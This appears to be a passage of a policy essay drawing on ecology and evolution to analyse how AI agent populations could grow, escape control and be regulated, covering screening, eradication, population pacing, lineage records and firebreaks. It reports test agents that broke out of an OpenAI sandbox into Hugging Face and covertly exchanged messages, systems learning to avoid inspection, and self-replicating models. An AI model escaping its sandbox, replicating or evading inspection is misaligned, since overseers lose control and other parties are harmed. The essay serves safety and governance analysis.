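Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation and c is the fraction of its normal growth that an instance gives up by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is h. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, it gives these results:

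| Accuracy of human help (s) | AI's own ability to recover (h) | Share of instances that help people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

The lineage stops helping people when it is only about a fifth as good at restoring itself as people are. A lineage can therefore still need people a great deal but gain nothing by helping them, so Butler's hope that machines would be kind while they needed people is too simple.

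AI systems' need for people can also fade without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoring and the AI population grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much help and h rises tenfold. If the population can keep growing without people, helping eventually stops for good. A third danger is that people may be tempted to leave it to others to check which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. With fewer checks, help goes less reliably to the systems that deserve it, so AI systems have less reason to earn it.

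Even a lineage that helps people may not help them enough. If a helpful instance does people as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence on people can grow without limit, at least half the instances need to be helpful. The best case in the table reaches only 20 per cent, so in the model people die out if AI can outgrow them without their help.

The outcome is different if AI systems can't restore themselves at all. A shrinking human population can then restore fewer of them, so each failure cuts the AI population further, and people recover. AI can't drive people to extinction in this version, though it can repeatedly reduce their numbers.

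Luck also mattered in Lo and Zhao's simulations. In two runs with the same starting point, people flourished in the one with five failures during the first human generation and declined in the one with a single failure. More failures slowed the AI population's growth and gave people time to develop their ability to restore it, which made helping people more worthwhile. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in their failures, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

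Direct control could replace rewards, but Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties don't deter systems from serving only themselves, while very harsh ones can favour systems that merely look helpful or learn to avoid inspection. If people later lift the restrictions, helpfulness gradually disappears unless something else rewards it.

These results depend on assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured. The model also uses population growth as its measure of human welfare, although populations can shrink when prosperous people choose to have fewer children. And it assumes that the habit of checking AI spreads only through inheritance, whereas a parliament could require it within a year. The conclusion least likely to depend on such details is that general human prosperity gives no AI lineage a reason to contribute, because its rivals share the benefits. People therefore have to direct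 their rewards to the lineages that help.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful result with a different model. In his simulations, moderate governance produces mutual benefit with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination or leave both sides stuck in an arrangement that benefits them little. But Chakraborty builds governance into the equations as a force that stabilises the relationship between people and AI, so the simulations can't show whether real institutions would keep providing it. Lo and Zhao's free riders are a reason to doubt that they would.

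### Could people and AI become one organism?

Partners that depend on each other completely sometimes merge. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks people and AI could do so, and would then evolve as a single unit. His paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) uses an experiment to illustrate how this could start. His laboratory filled 60 small wells with mixtures of two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Every two days, the researchers discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from an even balance and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the mixtures still contained both strains. When the researchers chose the survivors at random instead, the green strain, which grew faster, took over every well.

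The slower strain survived because selection acted on the mixture as a whole. Rainey suggests that a simple social rule could make selection act on people and AI in the same way. If every child received a device carrying a copy of what the parents' AI had learned, each person and device would form a unit that varied, reproduced and passed on its traits. Selection could then favour the units in which person and device worked best together, and the two would come to depend on each other more.

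This would be slow, since thirty-five human generations take about 900 years, while AI systems change in months. The slower strain also survived because researchers wanted both colours. A society that selected for something else, such as economic output, might not preserve what people value about being human.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a faster route, through businesses. Companies compete but don't normally have offspring. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could start a similar company by copying that system. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successors, and companies would tend to recruit and keep people who followed the AI's directions.

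The partner that started such a merger might not end up in charge. The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger between two kinds of microbe. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of the cell. The other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost nearly all their genes. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate to the AI they created.

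Mitochondria have had a secure place for well over a billion years, because almost no complex cell can live without them. But they aren't free, and even their security is incomplete. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, which has no mitochondria. Its ancestors lived without oxygen and got their energy in other ways, but they still needed mitochondria to help assemble certain proteins. Then they acquired bacterial genes that could do that job, and the mitochondria disappeared.

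## What would ecology have developers and regulators do?

Conservation agencies rarely wait for an ecosystem to restrain an invader. Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, the proceedings of a conference on eradicating invasive species from islands, put prevention first and eradication second. They prefer both to permanent control, which can require continued trapping, shooting or poisoning and can kill far more animals than one short eradication campaign. This order of priorities applies to AI better than the methods do.

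### Screening before entry

Australia screens new plant species before anyone may import them. An assessor answers 49 questions about a plant's biology, its undesirable traits and where it grows, then adds up the score. According to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a plant scoring below 1 may come in, one scoring above 6 may not, and anything in between needs further study. According to an economic analysis the paper cites, the system paid for itself within a decade and will save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

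Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues compared tests of the Australian weed risk assessment system in places as different as Florida, Hawaii and the Czech Republic (*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, 2008). On average, the system correctly identified 90 per cent of major invaders and 70 per cent of harmless species. A screen this accurate still makes many mistakes when invaders are rare. If people wanted to import 1,000 species, of which 20 would become major invaders and the rest were harmless, it would catch 18 of the invaders but fail to identify 294 of the harmless species as harmless.

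| | Invaders | Harmless species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 2 at most | 686 |
| Rejected or held for further study | At least 18 | 294 |

Only about 6 per cent of the species held back would have done serious harm. Even if every species held back is kept out permanently, the screen is worthwhile as long as an average invader costs more than about 16 times what an average harmless plant is worth. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung (2006), in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment*, concluded that the system's decisions are consistent with a high expected cost of letting in a weed by mistake. The burden on importers may also be small. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, applied the system's questions to 100 species that had entered the United States since 1995 and found that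 it would have rejected fewer than 10.

But the accuracy figures may be too high. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, objects that researchers often tested such screens on plants already known to be weeds. Some also used measurements from the invaded region, where plants free of their usual pests can look very different, whereas a real assessor has to judge a plant by how it behaves in its native range.

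Screening has a fairly close counterpart in AI. Lonsdale reports that people brought in 67 per cent of Australia's naturalised plants on purpose. Companies release AI models on purpose too, so in both cases somebody has a chance to refuse. But one of the best signs that a plant will become a weed is that it has already become one somewhere else, and a new model has no such history. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* describes a similar difficulty with genetically modified plants. The only way to show that a screen is reliable is to compare its predictions with outcomes, and there have been too few of these plants to do that.

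The shortage is worse for AI because no population of AI agents is known to have established itself outside its developers' control. The three risk indicators that Geist and colleagues derive from ecological models would need the same kind of checking before a regulator could use them to refuse a system.

The equivalent of a border check would also have to come before a developer first runs many copies of a new model with access to tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal testing, so a check just before release would have come too late.

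### Finding invaders while they are few

Some harmful species get past any screen, so agencies also look for new arrivals. In 2002, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn published a study of 53 weed infestations that California officials had tried to eradicate. The officials usually succeeded where the weeds covered less than a hectare, but they eradicated only about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares and about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose so steeply with area that Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success above 1,000 hectares very unlikely.

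Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested several factors thought crucial to eradication, and only the extent of the infestation predicted success. How quickly people reacted made no measurable difference. This may be because some invaders stay in a small area for years, so a slow response does no harm. AI agents might spread too quickly for that. A weed that doubles its area every year takes ten years to spread from 1 hectare to about 1,000, while agents that double in number every hour would increase about 1,000-fold in ten hours.

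The area people have to search limits eradication, and it can be much larger than the area the weeds cover. Panetta and Timmins (2004), in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, think people may be able to clear more than 1,000 hectares if a weed is easy to see, slow to reproduce and leaves few long-lived seeds. Rogue agents could have none of these traits. They could hide among ordinary programs and copy themselves within an hour, and a saved copy of a model's weights can still run after years on a disk. Long-lived seeds and hidden plants make even small infestations slow to clear. It took 39 years to eradicate one American weed from Queensland, where it occupied a single site of just over 50 hectares and a few outlying patches.

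Veitch and Clout list conditions that every eradication has to meet. Four of them could be much harder to meet if the targets were AI agents.

| Condition | Rats on an island | Rogue AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put every individual at risk | Spread poison bait over the whole island | Some may run on machines that defenders have no right to enter |
| Remove them faster than they reproduce | Finish within weeks | Possibly act within hours |
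| Prevent them from returning | Inspect boats and cargo | Anyone can download a public model and start again |
| Keep going to the end | Pay for checks after the last sighting | Keep searching for stored copies |

Eradication improves with practice. New Zealand has cleared Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first ones it cleared some forty years earlier. But it learned on isolated islands, where a failed attempt did not put the rest of the country at risk.

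Eradication also requires someone with the power to act. In 1999 Australian officials found an invasive mussel in a bay in Darwin Harbour, probably within six months of its arrival. They quickly quarantined the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel disappeared. The AI equivalent might be switching off a data centre and stopping all the legitimate work in it. In Italy, by contrast, campaigners for animals stopped the eradication of grey squirrels while the squirrels were still few. Veitch and Clout expect that later attempts at control will kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have.

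For early detection, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. It describes seven patterns of behaviour that, if observed consistently, could signal that an AI system was escaping control, and reports that some have already appeared in experiments or real use. Such a list helps only if someone has decided beforehand what to do about each sign. OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but testing continued.

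### Testing larger groups step by step

Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to adopt ecological red teaming and population pacing. Ecological red teaming means testing whether a population of agents could grow, rather than how a fixed group behaves. Population pacing means adding agents gradually and keeping their number below the estimated threshold for growth. A laboratory would measure how a group's success rate rises with its size, how many agents each success could add and how fast agents disappear. It would repeat these measurements for every new generation of models, because a more capable model probably has a lower threshold.

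In their earlier example, a population needed a 20 per cent success rate to grow. A laboratory that quadrupled the number of agents in each test would find success rates of 10 per cent with 16 agents, 14.3 per cent with 64 and 18.3 per cent with 256. If the trend continued, 1,024 agents would succeed 22.2 per cent of the time, enough for the population to grow. The laboratory should therefore stop at 256, even though every group it had tested would have shrunk.

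To measure a success rate of about 18 per cent to within two percentage points either way, the laboratory would need about 1,400 attempts, each by 256 agents. Crawley and Tanaka accept that such large tests are expensive. They cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues with up to 1,024 agents, whose success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of their number. So tests on this scale are possible, but success at breaking into computers may rise faster or slower than that.

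The rate at which agents disappear is harder to measure. A sealed laboratory has no banks to notice intruders or owners to unplug machines, so researchers would have to simulate these defenders or estimate the rate from real attacks. The test could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because a laboratory can be wrong that its test environment is sealed, as OpenAI was. A laboratory can also pace only its own agents, so a group below the threshold might rise above it if it could recruit agents from other companies.

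Despite these faults, pacing would catch a danger that tests of single agents can't detect. Crawley and Tanaka propose it in addition to the slower growth in capabilities that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for in September 2026. A laboratory could still cross the threshold if it slowed the release of more capable models but ran ever larger groups of the old ones.

### Controlling reproduction

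In an April paper, Müller and colleagues propose limiting the replication of AI systems, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it does not favour deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that human control over the reproduction of AI systems should be centralised, "absolute and complete".

Control has to be absolute if a single AI agent can start a lasting population, but not if an agent needs several hundred partners to start one. Until someone has measured how many agents it takes, it makes sense to be strict.

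Absolute control would be costly, though, because ordinary use of AI involves constant copying. A company may start thousands of copies of a model in the morning and stop them at night. A regulator would have to allow this while catching copies that no person had authorised. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the passage they quote calls for "cost-effective measures", so regulators who followed it would still have to compare costs.

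Rana and Singh propose rules that an inspector could check. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of every change to an agent's prompts, memories, tools, added weights and settings. After an accident, investigators could then find related agents with the same fault, much as cattle passports help vets trace animals from an infected herd. Agents could not rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to show that they could shut the system down even under unfamiliar conditions.

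These rules would bind careful developers more than criminals, who would keep no records. They also depend on how well developers carry them out. For example, Rana and Singh require agents to run in sandboxes, which are closed environments, and OpenAI's testers believed they were using one. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of their rules are simple bans. They don't say how many of the five properties of evolvable systems described earlier a system may have before the controls apply, and many ordinary coding agents already keep memories and use tools.

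A November 2026 experiment shows why counting an agent's properties would not be enough. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a language model wrote a "genome", code that built and trained offspring. The offspring wrote the code out again, sometimes with mutations that later generations inherited. They reproduced with heredity and variation, but in a closed environment that supplied the computing and training, as a cell supplies what a virus needs to reproduce. A less evolvable agent with access to the internet could be more dangerous, so a sensible threshold would give heavy weight to access.

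The experiment also suggests an easy safeguard. Models that copy their own weights can set their mutation rate to zero, after which the lineage copies itself exactly and stops evolving. A developer could require exact copies and check every one against its signature. Defenders would then face the same agent each time, although a harmful agent could still spread.

### Firebreaks and designed diversity

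Foresters clear strips of land, called firebreaks, to stop a fire spreading through a wood. For AI, a firebreak could be a barrier to sharing messages, passwords or updates between groups of systems. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 1,000 agents working together would tend to multiply, while ten separate groups of 100 would shrink. The barriers would have to hold, because a leak that joined five of the groups would create a population of 500, just above the growth threshold of 463. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, but they soon found ways to exchange messages.

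Firebreaks between AI systems also block useful cooperation. For example, the agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem worked in parallel groups that pooled their discoveries. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper, advises against unnecessary technical blocks on communication between AI systems or on the growth of their abilities. It proposes letting AI systems improve themselves with people involved, and studying when those people could safely step back. But a developer can't tell whether a barrier is unnecessary without knowing what the agents would do without it. As a compromise, developers could open a barrier for a particular task, monitor what passes through and close it afterwards.

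Designed diversity is a remedy for monoculture, in which one fault affects most of a system. A regulator might require hospitals or power companies to use AI from more than one developer. It could measure diversity by running the same attacks and difficult cases on every system and recording how often the systems fail on the same ones. This would be a better measure than the number of developers, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. As with operating systems, variety would cost more and give attackers more ways in.

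### Where the proposals conflict

Central control over the copying of AI systems is easiest when there are few developers and no model weights are public, but those conditions are also likely to make the systems most alike. Strict rules could also reduce variety by driving out smaller developers. A compliance cost of ten million dollars a year would barely affect a giant company but might lead a university laboratory to stop building models.

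A partial solution is to divide control, as Australia does with imported plants. One government decides which species may enter, while many separate nurseries choose what to breed and sell. An AI regulator could similarly set common rules for copying and leave model design to many developers. But if every agent needed a valid signature from one authority, the whole system would depend on that authority, as an ecosystem depends on a keystone species. A mistake there could stop hospital systems everywhere, and anyone who stole its signing key could approve rogue agents.

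Brin's plan for AI systems to police one another conflicts with several of these measures. Defensive systems might have to multiply quickly during an attack, but pacing and central approval would slow them down, and firebreaks could keep them from reaching the machines they needed to clean. Regulators could approve a reserve of defensive agents in advance, but a large group of agents with permission to enter other people's computers is one of the things pacing is meant to prevent.

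Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to make their measurements available for oversight. But the threshold would also be useful to anyone planning to release harmful agents, so laboratories might do better to give the exact figures only to inspectors.

### Who had acted by late 2026?

Who can apply these measures depends on where the agents run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A single organisation can separate its own agents or switch them off. On the open internet, controls depend on shared infrastructure and collective action. OpenAI could have stopped its accident where it began, but the accident then spread to another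 company's computers.

By late 2026, laboratories and governments had taken up parts of these proposals. AISI and others had tested whether agents could copy themselves. Anthropic had studied how groups of agents collude, sabotage one another or fail to cooperate, and Microsoft had examined a network of more than a hundred agents. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that such studies keep the population fixed, so they can't show whether it would grow. OpenAI's published hacking results still covered groups of no more than 16 agents.

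Regulation had a similar gap. Rana and Singh reviewed existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the US government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. They found that many focus on a system's intended use, abilities, security and human oversight, which is not enough to identify when AI systems have become a population that can evolve. Reid and colleagues describe populations of agents that copy themselves or capture shared infrastructure, but their report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to any action.
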